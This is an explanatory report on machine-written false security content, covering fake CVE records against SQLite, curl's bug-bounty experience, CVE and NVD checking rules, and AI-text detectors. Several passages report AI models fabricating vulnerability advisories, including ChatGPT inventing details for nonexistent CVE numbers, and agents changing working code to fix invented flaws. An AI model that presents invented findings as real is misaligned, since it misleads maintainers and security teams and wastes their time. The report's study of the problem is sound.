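# Low-quality synthetic security content and its effect on future model training data

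## From security writing on the web to what a model learns

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner never allowed, such as run a stranger's code or reveal private data. People who find vulnerabilities usually write them up in public so that others can install a fix, and over the decades this has produced a large open literature on how software fails. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn much of what they know about security from that literature, and they now write part of it. Some machine-written advisories, bug reports and exploit code are accurate and useful. The rest, published unchecked and either false or useless to readers, is called slop. The worry is that later models will learn from slop and be worse at security work that people depend on.

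### Who writes public security knowledge

Software vendors publish advisories about their products, as do the maintainers of open-source projects, many of whom are volunteers. Independent researchers tend to report a flaw privately, sometimes through a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports), and publish the details once a fix exists. They may add a proof of concept, which is code or input that triggers the flaw so that others can confirm it. Security firms, news sites and bloggers then retell all this for their readers.

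Detection engineers write the rules that monitoring tools use to recognise attacks. In *The PoC Pollution Problem*, h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025) describe how, when a new flaw appears, these engineers immediately pull exploit code from the code-hosting site GitHub and search blog posts for details. The two complain that broken machine-written exploits now waste the engineers' time and leave blind spots in the resulting rules.

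Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue founded in 1999, links the scattered accounts by giving each entry, or CVE record, a unique number. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains it with sponsorship from the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service, republishes the records, typically within an hour according to the NVD, and adds severity scores and product data to some of them. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that more than 67,000 records had been published in 2026 by 18 September.

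### One vulnerability, from report to scanner

On 29 November 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages, through the bug bounty program of Meta, which created React. The flaw was in a feature that lets a page in the browser call a function on the server. React decodes the browser's request into a function call, and an attacker could send a malicious request that ran their code on the server during decoding, without logging in.

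According to React's published timeline (2025), Meta's security researchers confirmed the flaw the next day. The team had a fix on 1 December and began validating it with hosting companies. On 3 December it released the fix and disclosed the flaw as CVE-2025-55182, with the highest possible severity score, 10.0. Meta can issue CVE numbers itself, and the change history in NVD's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025) shows that the record came from "Facebook, Inc.", Meta's former name.

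CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-041* (2025) then restated the affected packages and fixed versions for European institutions, citing React's post. On 5 December, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers already use, and GCVE (2025), another public database, reproduced CISA's listing. That listing links to the NVD entry, which links back to CISA's catalogue. So the number of pages that repeat a claim is a poor guide to how many people checked it.

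Scanners search an organisation's systems for known flaws. They depend on the same records, and small details in a record can make them miss a flaw. Next.js, a popular framework, includes its own copy of React's code and does not list React as a separate component. Davidson (2025) explains in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that many tools therefore failed to recognise Next.js as vulnerable. For this reason Next.js received its own CVE number, which the catalogue now treats as a duplicate.

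False material also spread by these routes. By the evening of 3 December, US time, Davidson was warning about supposed proofs of concept that worked only if a developer had deliberately let visitors call a dangerous function, such as one that runs system commands. The real flaw can be exploited without this. Publications and even some vulnerability databases had linked to these supposed proofs, and someone who tried one on a server and saw nothing happen could wrongly conclude that the server was safe.

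A working exploit for React2Shell became public about thirty hours after the flaw was disclosed, and Rapid7 had validated it by the afternoon of 4 December (*React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, 2025). VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, says that what was on GitHub before the working exploit appeared was "AI noise". It later counted 128 exploits for the flaw, 72 of them in repositories with no stars. Trend Micro, counting more widely, found nearly 145 "of various quality".

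### Who has to check what

Several people tested the React flaw for themselves. No rule of the catalogue obliged them to.

A CVE numbering authority, or CNA, is an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to assign numbers and publish records within an agreed scope. Many are vendors that cover their own products, as OpenAI (2025) does. Others are open-source foundations, national response teams, research groups and bug bounty companies. The authority closest to the product gets the first chance to assign a number. If it declines, or fails to answer within 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, a supervising authority decides whether the flaw exists and can hand the job to an authority of last resort, such as MITRE.

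The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, require "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists before an authority assigns it a CVE number. The authority decides what counts as reasonable, and nobody has to reproduce the flaw. An authority that cannot decide after a good-faith effort should "err on the side of assignment", so that people have a number to use when discussing the issue. A record must name a product, give the type or cause of the flaw if the authority can determine it, describe the flaw in prose and link to at least one public page other than the record itself. That page can be an advisory someone posted on GitHub the same week.

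The rules also recommend that an authority try to notify the software's supplier, but authorities of last resort may skip this to save effort when the supplier is not itself an authority. Hipp (2026), in *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, says that MITRE never contacted his project about the fabricated SQLite records it published in July 2026. The 2026 rules do not require the vendor to confirm a vulnerability before it gets a number, although an undated NVD explainer, *CNAs and CVE Counting*, describes this as a requirement. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, describes the practice more accurately in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*. He writes that MITRE and most authorities that assign numbers for other people's code work on "the honor system", because they often lack the money, software or access to verify a report.

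The NVD then analyzes the records it selects. Its staff read the linked pages, search the web for more, classify the type of weakness and list the affected products, and a second person reviews the result. They use only public material, and the process does not include running the software. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, calls this analysis a safety net that broke in 2024, when the NVD fell behind. That may overstate how well it worked before. Careful reading can catch a fake report that cites a nonexistent function, but a fluent one with plausible details would have had a fair chance of passing even when the NVD was keeping up.

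NIST, the standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, no longer has time to analyze every flaw submitted to it. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since 15 April 2026 NIST has given priority to flaws that CISA lists as being exploited, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software NIST classes as critical. The others still appear in the database, labelled as not currently scheduled for analysis (NIST, 2026).

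The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets a stricter standard for leading AI companies that want to assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other people's software. They must supply "reproducible evidence" and "human validation". OpenAI and Anthropic have received temporary status, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Requirements for existing authorities have not changed, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). People who request a number through MITRE's public form, which by Berger's account involves no real identity check, also don't have to show that a flaw can be reproduced. CISA's September framework for improving the catalogue proposes measuring how often records need correction after publication, but Mascellino notes that it sets no target or deadline.

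### What a severity score measures

Many organisations use a score from 0 to 10 to decide which security flaws to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) derives this score from a short questionnaire. The questions cover whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a login or a click by the victim, and how badly it damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system.

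In version 3.1, which the NVD still uses alongside version 4.0, a formula turns the answers into an exploitability score and an impact score and adds the two. A flaw that anyone can easily trigger over the network, without logging in or needing a user to click anything, gets about 3.89 for exploitability. Total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability gives about 5.87 for impact. The sum is 9.76, which the formula rounds up to 9.8. If the damage also spreads beyond the vulnerable component, the score reaches the maximum of 10.0. Scores of 9.0 and above are labeled "critical".

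The formula for a severity score takes only claims about the flaw as input, so an alarming enough description produces a high score whether or not the flaw exists. An outsider who submits a report through MITRE's form can propose a score, and the NVD no longer routinely calculates its own when a numbering authority has supplied one.

### How a model learns from text

Training data comes largely from web crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each one. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes such copies for anyone to use, and AI companies also run their own crawlers. Engineers extract the text, remove duplicates and pages that look worthless, and add books, code and other collections. The result is the training corpus, the text and code from which the model learns. For the React flaw, a crawler could have collected React's own post, the CERT-EU summary,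 several database entries and any of the 128 exploits on GitHub. A crawler that visited GitHub only on the morning of 4 December 2025 would have collected mostly invalid exploits.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of learning from that corpus. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that follows, its error on that token is −ln *p*. In the sentence "React fixed the flaw in version 19.0.1", a model that gave the final "1" a probability of 0.2 has an error of about 1.6 on that token, and one that gave it 0.9 has an error of about 0.1. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the error slightly smaller. It does this over trillions of tokens. The calculation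 doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so if the page had named the wrong version, the same adjustment would have made the wrong version more probable.

Developers who want a model that specializes in security may follow this with continued pretraining. The calculation is the same, but the corpus is much smaller and consists of, say, CVE records, advisories and exploit code. The same amount of slop therefore makes up a much larger share of it. If ten million tokens of slop get through, they are one part in a million of a general corpus of ten trillion tokens, but one part in a hundred of a security corpus of one billion.

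Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that teaches the model how to behave on particular tasks. Developers train it on questions paired with good answers, or let it attempt a task many times and reinforce the attempts that score well. In security work, the score can come from a test that does not depend on the model, such as running an exploit to see whether it works.

A deployed model can also read live pages while it answers a question, which does not change its parameters. If MITRE rejects a false record on Friday, a model that looks it up on Saturday will find the rejection, but a model that trained on the record keeps whatever it learned from the record until somebody trains it further.

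Fabricated security content can also do damage when an AI agent reads it while working. Berger warns that an agent assigned to repair a fabricated flaw may look for a function that never existed and change working code in the process. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* describes the resulting loop, in which one AI writes the advisory, overstretched staff let it through, and another AI tries to fix the bug. This is a reason to worry, but the problem would exist even if no model ever trained on slop, so it is not evidence for the argument about training data.

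### The worry as five premises

Spelled out, the argument about training data goes like this:

1. Machines produce false security content in quantity.
2. That content is a growing share of public text, and hard to sort from the rest.
3. It survives the selection of training data.
4. Training on it makes models worse, either because models learn from the output of earlier models over several generations (the usual name for the resulting loss of quality or variety is model collapse) or because they learn particular falsehoods.
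5. Worse models weaken oversight, meaning the checking of software and of AI systems by people, or by tools that people trust.

The full conclusion needs all five claims, and each can be true or false separately. False security content could be plentiful but a falling share of the web if accurate machine-written text is growing faster. Slop could also be a rising share of the web and still be rare in training corpora, if the people who build them favour sources with a record of accuracy. For example, excluding every GitHub repository without a star would have removed more than half of the React exploits on VulnCheck's list, although it would also remove plenty of sound code that nobody has noticed.

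The effect of contamination, the presence of slop in a training corpus, also depends on how much accurate text covers the same subject. A false claim about a famous flaw appears alongside hundreds of accurate pages, while a false claim about an obscure library may be the only text on the subject. The two kinds of harm in the fourth premise, reduced variety and learned falsehoods, can also occur separately. Entirely accurate machine-written text could still reduce variety if successive generations of models trained on little else, and a single human forger could teach a model something false even if no model trained on another model's output.

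The last premise depends on how much of the checking relies on what models remember. If a model proposes a vulnerability and a person then compiles the program and triggers the crash, a model with worse knowledge wastes time and misses more bugs, but the confirmed bugs are still real. If the model's opinion is the check, its errors go into the result. Models can also be poor checkers for reasons unrelated to slop, so weak oversight alone isn't evidence for the other four premises.

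## What low-quality synthetic security content is, with documented cases

Measuring how much false security content machines produce requires a rule for what to count. Text is slop only if a machine wrote it, nobody checked it before passing it on, and it is false or useless to its readers. A false advisory made up by a person is therefore not slop.

RedMonk, a firm that analyses the software industry, describes slop in open source as what people produce when they paste a problem into ChatGPT and submit the answer without checking whether it works. Others use the word for anything AI helped make. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, a program for transferring data over networks, objects to this broader use in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026). He reserves the word for content that is wrong, misleading or otherwise bad.

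The number of reports that count as slop depends heavily on the definition. In the months before October 2026, curl received hundreds of vulnerability reports, and Stenberg says every one involved AI to some extent. All of them were slop under the loose definition, but almost none were under his.

Some parts of the definition are also easier to establish than others. Someone can usually test whether a claimed flaw exists by compiling the program and trying it. Usefulness depends on the reader. People mostly guess at machine authorship from style, and they infer that nobody checked the content when it contains mistakes that any check would have caught.

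### The SQLite advisories of July 2026

In late July 2026, someone opened a new GitHub repository and published 55 vulnerability advisories in it. Many concerned SQLite, a small database engine used in phones, browsers and many other programs. Coopersmith noted that others concerned libraw, a library for reading camera images, and ESP32-audioI2S, which plays audio on a cheap microcontroller. Within days, the CVE catalogue had records for some of them. Each record linked to the matching advisory in the repository, so the unchecked advisory itself served as the public page that the catalogue's rules require.

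JFrog, the software security company where Berger works, examined six of the SQLite records. The NVD gave them severity scores between 7.5 and 9.8, with three in the critical range, and CISA's additions to the records matched those scores. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, scored one of the nonexistent flaws 10.0 and lowered it to 7.6 a day later.

All six advisories described a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. Attackers can sometimes exploit such an error to run their own code. JFrog's researchers downloaded SQLite's official source, switched to the exact versions the advisories named and compared the code with the claims. They then compiled those versions in isolated containers with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs, and ran each proof of concept exactly as written. None triggered a memory error.

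| Record | Score | Claim in the advisory | What JFrog found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | Flaw in `exprComputeOperands()` in version 3.41.0 | That version has no such function. The query ran normally. |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | Flaw in `ExprListDelete()`, fixed in 3.51.3 | Version 3.51.3 made no change to the file in question. The query was not valid SQL. |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | Flaw at two given lines of `expr.c` | One line is a comment, the other an unrelated memory allocation. The query ran normally. |
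| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | Flaw involving `jsonBlobEdit()` in 3.41.0 | That version has no such function. The input was malformed. |
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | Flaw at lines 3555 and 3575 of `json.c` | The file has 2,706 lines. The input was malformed. |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | Code reads a list after deleting it | SQLite clears the pointer right after deletion. The query returned correct results. |

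The missing functions do exist in SQLite, and the mistake was pairing them with an older version. SQLite's developers added `exprComputeOperands()` in mid-2025 and `jsonBlobEdit()` in another release after 3.41.0. A reviewer who searched the current source would probably have found both names and might have stopped there. The flaw described in the advisory for CVE-2026-51302 also required a second function, `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg()`, to free memory. That function only puts a register number back on a list for reuse, so the flaw was impossible, but a reviewer would have to read the function to see this.

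Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator, began receiving emails about the records on 29 July. He wrote that SUSE, a Linux company, had run many of them through Claude, Anthropic's model, and that the verdict was "fabricated". JFrog's analysis is dated 30 July. On 31 July MITRE rejected the whole batch in a single change to the catalogue's public repository. Hipp confirmed on 4 August that the records had been taken down and credited outside pressure, since in his experience MITRE ignores the SQLite developers. He also complained that MITRE publishes records without asking for validation but demands it before removing them. JFrog reported its findings separately to GitHub's advisory database, Red Hat and the NVD to help them correct their own entries.

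JFrog counted 54 fabricated advisories across the whole repository and one that contained a real bug. It published detailed checks for only six, so readers have to trust JFrog on the total, though Hipp described a random sample with no valid entries, which is consistent with that count.

The evidence that the advisories were false is very strong. It is also unlikely that anyone had tested them, since one proof of concept was not valid SQL. The evidence that a machine wrote them is the weakest, because JFrog relied on GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written, and such programs make mistakes. Berger does not say who ran the repository or why. If the purpose was to plant false information in reference databases, the case would also be an attempt to poison them. The definition of slop leaves out motive, which is useful because outsiders can rarely establish it.

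### What happened at curl

The SQLite batch was a single event, but curl has a record of several years, and Stenberg has published figures during that time. In *The pressure*, he estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations.

curl opened its bug bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes for other organisations. Rewards went from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Most reports were wrong from the start. By spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, curl had received 129 reports over two years, and 17 of them, or 13%, described real vulnerabilities. By the beginning of 2024 the total since the bounty opened stood at 64 confirmed out of 415. Another 77 described ordinary bugs or something similar. Stenberg did not mind the rest much, because people who had simply searched the code for suspicious patterns sent in reports that he could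 dismiss quickly.

Language models made bad reports take longer to dismiss. On 28 December 2023, a HackerOne user with a decent reputation reported a buffer overflow in curl's WebSocket code. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes, found nothing and asked where the overflow was. The user's answers repeatedly contradicted the code, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

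In May 2025 the curl project received a report of a "novel exploit" in its handling of HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's main protocol. The report included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool that shows a program's state when it crashes. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of Stenberg's talk at the FOSDEM developer conference, the function at the centre of the report did not exist and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

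The share of submissions that turned out to be vulnerabilities fell from somewhat more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg also thought that some of the weak reports that did not look machine-written came from people misled by an AI. Such reports are hard to classify in a count of slop because a person wrote them but the mistake came from an AI.

Stenberg tried a form that asked reporters to declare AI use, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. He also tried banning users, who could open new accounts, and public shaming, which helped only a little. On 31 January 2026 curl ended the bounty and moved its reporting to GitHub. This was inconvenient because GitHub emailed complete reports and gave the project no way to publish invalid reports or tag them as slop. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without a bounty.

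From around March 2026, by Stenberg's account, the reports became detailed and mostly sound. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, quotes him as saying in April that curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports". Later in the spring, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. Halfway through one release cycle, twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were awaiting publication, a record for the project. None of the vulnerabilities found in the last few years was worse than medium severity.

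On 22 October Stenberg wrote that slop reports had been "practically gone" since spring. Current reports are typically correct but are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines. They often include a working way to reproduce the problem, which used to be a hard part of a reporter's job. He added that AI tools, like human reporters, are still poor at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug and at judging severity.

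At curl, eventually all reports were machine-written, but almost none were slop. Using the share of machine-written reports to measure slop would therefore show it rising when it was falling.

It is harder to say why the slop stopped, because within a few weeks the rewards ended, the reporting site changed twice and, judging by the reports, the tools improved. Early in February Stenberg thought that ending the bounty might not make much difference, but a few weeks later he wrote that the flood had dried up substantially. curl may also be an unusual case. HackerOne found that its report volume rose sharply while volume at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or dipped slightly.

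curl's approach to publishing reports matters more for training data than any of these rates. The project wants to publish every report once it has dealt with it, including the wrong ones, along with the discussion. A crawler that collects such a page gets both the invented flaw and the maintainers' rebuttal, while a false report that a company rejects in private never reaches a crawler. The number of bad bug reports is therefore a poor measure of how much slop is on the web.

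### False reports and too many true ones

In the same month that Stenberg declared the slop gone, contrary news came from Google. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty programme, which had paid between $100 and $31,337 for flaws since August 2022. According to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". It still accepts reports about its supply chain (how software is built and distributed) and will process reports already submitted. It expects to give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

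Reports judged "not valid" can still describe real bugs. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, describes a warning that Google gave in March about AI-generated reports. Some contained hallucinated explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes, such as buffer overflows, in code that never runs or where the mistake hardly matters for security. If the sender of the second kind of report never checked whether the code could run, the claim of a vulnerability is slop, but the bug is real and someone may want to fix it. Google has not said how many of the invalid reports were of each kind.

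Rewards may explain part of the difference between Google and curl. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes two similar cases from the spring, when curl's reports were getting better. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false positives or low-quality AI findings. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports". Both were paying for reports at the time, unlike curl. Money can't be the whole explanation, because an audience member at Stenberg's FOSDEM talk described a 600% increase in reports to a project that had never offered a reward.

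Some of the strain comes from real vulnerabilities. GrapheneOS, a project that builds a security-focused version of Android, says that vulnerabilities found by AI models inside and outside Google have "completely overwhelmed" the company and are affecting how it handles Android fixes. One of Google's own AI agents, PageBreak, has found more than 500 flaws of a single type in the company's web applications.

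Correct reports take work too. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and that some now get hundreds at once (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). He estimates that each report takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's unpaid time. A hundred reports would take 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty working weeks, whether or not any of them was true. Stenberg notes in his October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that better reports take longer to process. Multiple people now run the same tools on the same code, so projects also receive the same correct finding several times.

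A paused bounty or an exhausted maintainer is therefore evidence that reports arrive faster than people can deal with them, but only weak evidence of how many were false. Bugcrowd and Google provide better evidence, since both say that most of the reports they received were bad, but neither gives separate counts of invented and harmless flaws.

The most widely quoted figure of that month concerns pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, from the Linux Foundation, estimates that 25% of incoming pull requests are low-quality "AI slop", rising to 31% in large projects. Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that the foundation recruited the survey's 234 respondents through its own newsletters and through partners such as Red Hat. The 25% is the average guess of the 111 respondents who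 answered that question, and nobody inspected the pull requests.

The guesses may still be sensible. Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* describes submissions that look clean at first but are untested and show no understanding of how the whole program fits together. Among maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors, 64% say reviews now take longer. But a respondent who counted every AI-assisted change as slop would give a very different number from one who counted only the useless ones. Zorz's summary of the same figure refers to changes that are "low quality or AI-generated".

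In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Vanderose (2026) counted pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. The number began to increase in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers usually closed these requests within three days and rarely merged them. Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in 14% of cases. Most maintainers gave no reason for the label. The reasons others gave ranged from a failed build, which anyone can confirm, to "looks AI to me", which is about origin, not quality. An unknown share of the pull requests counted would therefore not meet the definition used here.

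At curl, pull requests were never as much of a problem as vulnerability reports. Around 200 automated jobs compile and test each proposed change, and Stenberg sees no need for a person to look at one until it passes. Written claims about flaws had no comparable check, which may help explain why slop gathers in prose about vulnerabilities more than in code.

### Cases at the edge

Berger says the one real bug among the 55 advisories came with unverified CVE metadata, the fields that give details such as affected products and versions. He doesn't identify the bug. A security team would want to know about it but would be foolish to rely on the rest of the record. Judging single claims makes more sense here than judging whole documents, but people who select training data mostly have to keep or drop whole documents. Dropping the entire repository would have excluded one real bug and 54 false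 ones, which is an easy choice. The decision would be much harder for a source with the proportions reversed.

People were filing worthless reports long before they had language models. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of HackerOne's public archive, includes an example from December 2018. A bounty programme received a report titled "HTTP PUT method enabled" with a critical severity rating. Reviewers closed it as spam because the sender had reused a demonstration that was already public.

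Two commenters on Hipp's forum thread report similar problems in the CVE catalogue. Simon Slavin, who works on another project that attracts CVE records, says many of them start from incorrect facts or reasoning. A user called nyan says that for years MITRE's own records contained made-up reference links, some to sites that did not exist and some to unrelated ones, and believes MITRE added them itself. nyan calls the links "hallucinated", though it is unclear whether this means software produced them. Neither commenter names a record, and their accounts don't show how common the errors were.

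Publicly available security text already contained errors before 2022, so only the errors that machines have added support the concern about low-quality synthetic content.

Whether a report is useless can depend on who receives it. Zheng and colleagues found two nearly identical reports about clickjacking, in which an attacker hides a real page inside another so that visitors click on things they cannot see. Palo Alto Software accepted one, fixed the problem and paid the reporter. Kubernetes, a project that manages large groups of servers, rejected the other as low impact. The successful reporter had a reputation score of 8,342 on HackerOne and the other had 44, so the flaw itself may not fully explain the different outcomes.

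Low-quality security content also includes academic papers. Haitham Al-Sinani and Chris Mitchell study the use of AI in ethical hacking, which means attacking systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses. Google Scholar alerts kept recommending papers on the subject that turned out to be nearly empty. Many had appeared on ResearchGate, a site where academics share their work, in February 2025 alone. *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* (Al-Sinani and Mitchell, 2025) lists eight warning signs, including a lack of experiments, near-identical reference lists, sequentially numbered file names and authors with no trace elsewhere.

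They strongly believe that AI wrote these papers but have no proof, and they allow that people may have put some of them together with minimal effort. Much of the text isn't false. For example, the claim that AI makes security testing more efficient is too vague to be wrong. If the suspicion is correct, the papers are slop because nobody learns anything from them, and a filter for factual errors would miss them.

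Al-Sinani and Mitchell suspect that the papers exist to raise the citation counts of people they cite. To test whether that could work, they had ChatGPT write a paper on digital forensics, labeled it as an experiment on the title page and at the end, and uploaded it under fictitious names with references to several of the suspect papers. Within 24 hours the citation counts of those papers had gone up, and ResearchGate had not removed the fake by the time they wrote up their results. They uploaded only one paper and could not rule out other causes for the increase. Still, the result suggests why someone would publish text that nobody is supposed to read, which the bounty cases don't explain.

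### How slop arises

A 2024 experiment shows fairly directly how a model comes to write a convincing advisory for a vulnerability that doesn't exist. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) drew 100 real CVE numbers at random from GitHub's advisory database. They used a script to generate another 100 in the same format and confirmed that none of these appeared in the NVD. They gave all 200 to ChatGPT between April and June 2024 and asked for a title, affected product, severity, date and description for each. They do not name the version of the underlying model.

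One evaluator then judged whether a reader might take each answer for a genuine advisory. Of 100 answers about real numbers, 96 passed, as did 97 of those about invented numbers. The evaluator also compared the answers about real numbers with the published advisories and classed 95 as totally different, three as quite different and two as somewhat different. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether the invented numbers were real, it flagged none of them as fake.

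This is roughly what one would expect from the way these models learn. Every advisory has the same parts in much the same wording, so the form is common in training data and a model learns to predict it well. The link between a particular number and a particular flaw may appear on only a few pages, and apart from the year, the digits give no information about the flaw. A model can therefore produce the form of an advisory even when it hasn't learned the content.

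ChatGPT did much better when the researchers gave it a real advisory and asked for the CVE number, getting 94 of 100 right. When they gave it the advisories it had written for the same real flaws, it returned the original number once in 100 tries. When they gave it the advisories it had written for invented numbers, it answered with a real CVE number in ten cases. This attached a fictitious flaw to a genuine entry, which is a worse error for a later reader or model than a number with no entry.

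The design probably made ChatGPT look somewhat worse than it was. Its instructions were to return the labelled fields "without other text", which left little room to say that it did not know the number. One person did all the grading, and the test is more than two years old. A model that can search the catalogue before it answers can easily discover that a number does not exist, and when SUSE used Claude on the SQLite records, the newer model caught this sort of fabrication. The experiment does explain the slop of 2024 and 2025, when people asked chatbots for vulnerabilities and the chatbots invented them.

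People have little reason to hesitate before passing on an AI's answer, because asking costs almost nothing and checking is expensive. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of an application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time each, reviewing them all would cost about $128,000, before any fixes. If the person who runs the scan forwards the findings unread, the recipient bears that cost.

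Not all bad reports contain fabricated details, and the HackerOne study better shows their variety. Zheng and colleagues collected 9,942 reports that HackerOne had made public, of which 1,400 (14%) were invalid. Because only some reports become public, that percentage doesn't measure how often people submit bad ones. Curl's experience suggests that most submitted reports can be invalid.

The researchers sorted the reasons for rejection in one class of reports, information disclosure, where a system supposedly reveals something it should not. A few reasons concern false claims, such as problems nobody could reproduce. Most concern true observations that do not matter: a version number that is already public, a password used only for testing, behaviour the designers intended, a flaw in somebody else's product, or a problem another person had already reported. The archive does not record whether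 a person or a machine wrote each report, so the researchers cannot tell how much of this is slop. The findings do help explain why Stenberg still finds AI tools weak at distinguishing bugs from vulnerabilities. Making that distinction requires knowing what a system's owners consider harmful, and the code often does not contain that information.

Models also struggled to tell valid reports from invalid ones when Zheng and colleagues asked them to act as reviewers. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) recognised 91% of the valid reports in a test set but only 28% of the invalid ones. When the researchers gave it similar past cases along with the reasons for rejection, the share of invalid information disclosure reports it caught rose from 29% to 86%, and it still accepted 89% of the valid ones.

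## Telling machine-written text from human text, and false text from true

Anyone who wants to keep slop out of a document collection has to ask separately whether a person or a machine wrote each document and whether its claims are true, though people often treat an answer to one question as an answer to both. Nearly all of curl's vulnerability reports in autumn 2026 were machine-written, and most were correct. HackerOne's archive contains worthless reports from years before ChatGPT existed.

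Authorship detectors are much easier to use than methods for checking truth, because they need only the text and not outside evidence such as the source code of the program it describes.

An authorship detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags. Most detectors produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off at which a text counts as machine-written. A stricter cut-off lowers both rates, so sensitivity means little without the false-positive rate at the same cut-off.

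### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples of human and machine writing. Researchers often use Open Pangram, a free model from Pangram Labs. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it. They collected reviews, news articles, short fiction and educational web pages that people had written before 2022, and had a commercial language model write a matching text for each one. Models also edited the human originals, with instructions ranging from fixing mistakes to rewriting the text more descriptively.

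A program then measured how far each edited text had moved from its original. One method converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures the distance between the lists. Another counts how many phrases in the edited text have a close match in the original. The team fine-tuned ordinary language models to predict the size of the change from the edited text alone. The finished detector gives a text a score from 0, for purely human, to 1, for purely machine-written. The best version was right 94% of the time when separating human texts from those with any AI involvement.

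That figure was measured on text much like the training data, which included no collection of vulnerability advisories. A classifier learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may have little to do with authorship in general. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of style and reached an F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and the share of flags that are correct) of 0.97 on one benchmark. The classifiers did much worse on other kinds of text and on the output of other models, and the features that mattered most differed markedly between datasets.

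Web pages saved before 2022 are a good test for false positives, because almost none of them can be machine-written. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off of the detector Open Pangram so that it flagged 1% of human texts in a benchmark. It then flagged 72% of the machine-written English texts in RAID, a separate benchmark made largely with models from around 2023. But it also flagged 4.5% of 1.3 million English pages from before 2022. These false flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them. The rate was 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language.

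Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used the same model with a different cut-off and flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Pew also compared Open Pangram with the company's commercial detector, Pangram 3.3, and found they agreed on 96% of pages. Most pages are human-written, so two detectors that rarely flag anything would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

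Visokay and colleagues found that the newer commercial version, Pangram 4, flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, and their figures imply a sensitivity of about 87% on RAID. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts but missed 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences. The miss rate depended strongly on which model version had rewritten the abstracts, so a detector's error rates can go out of date when a new model appears.

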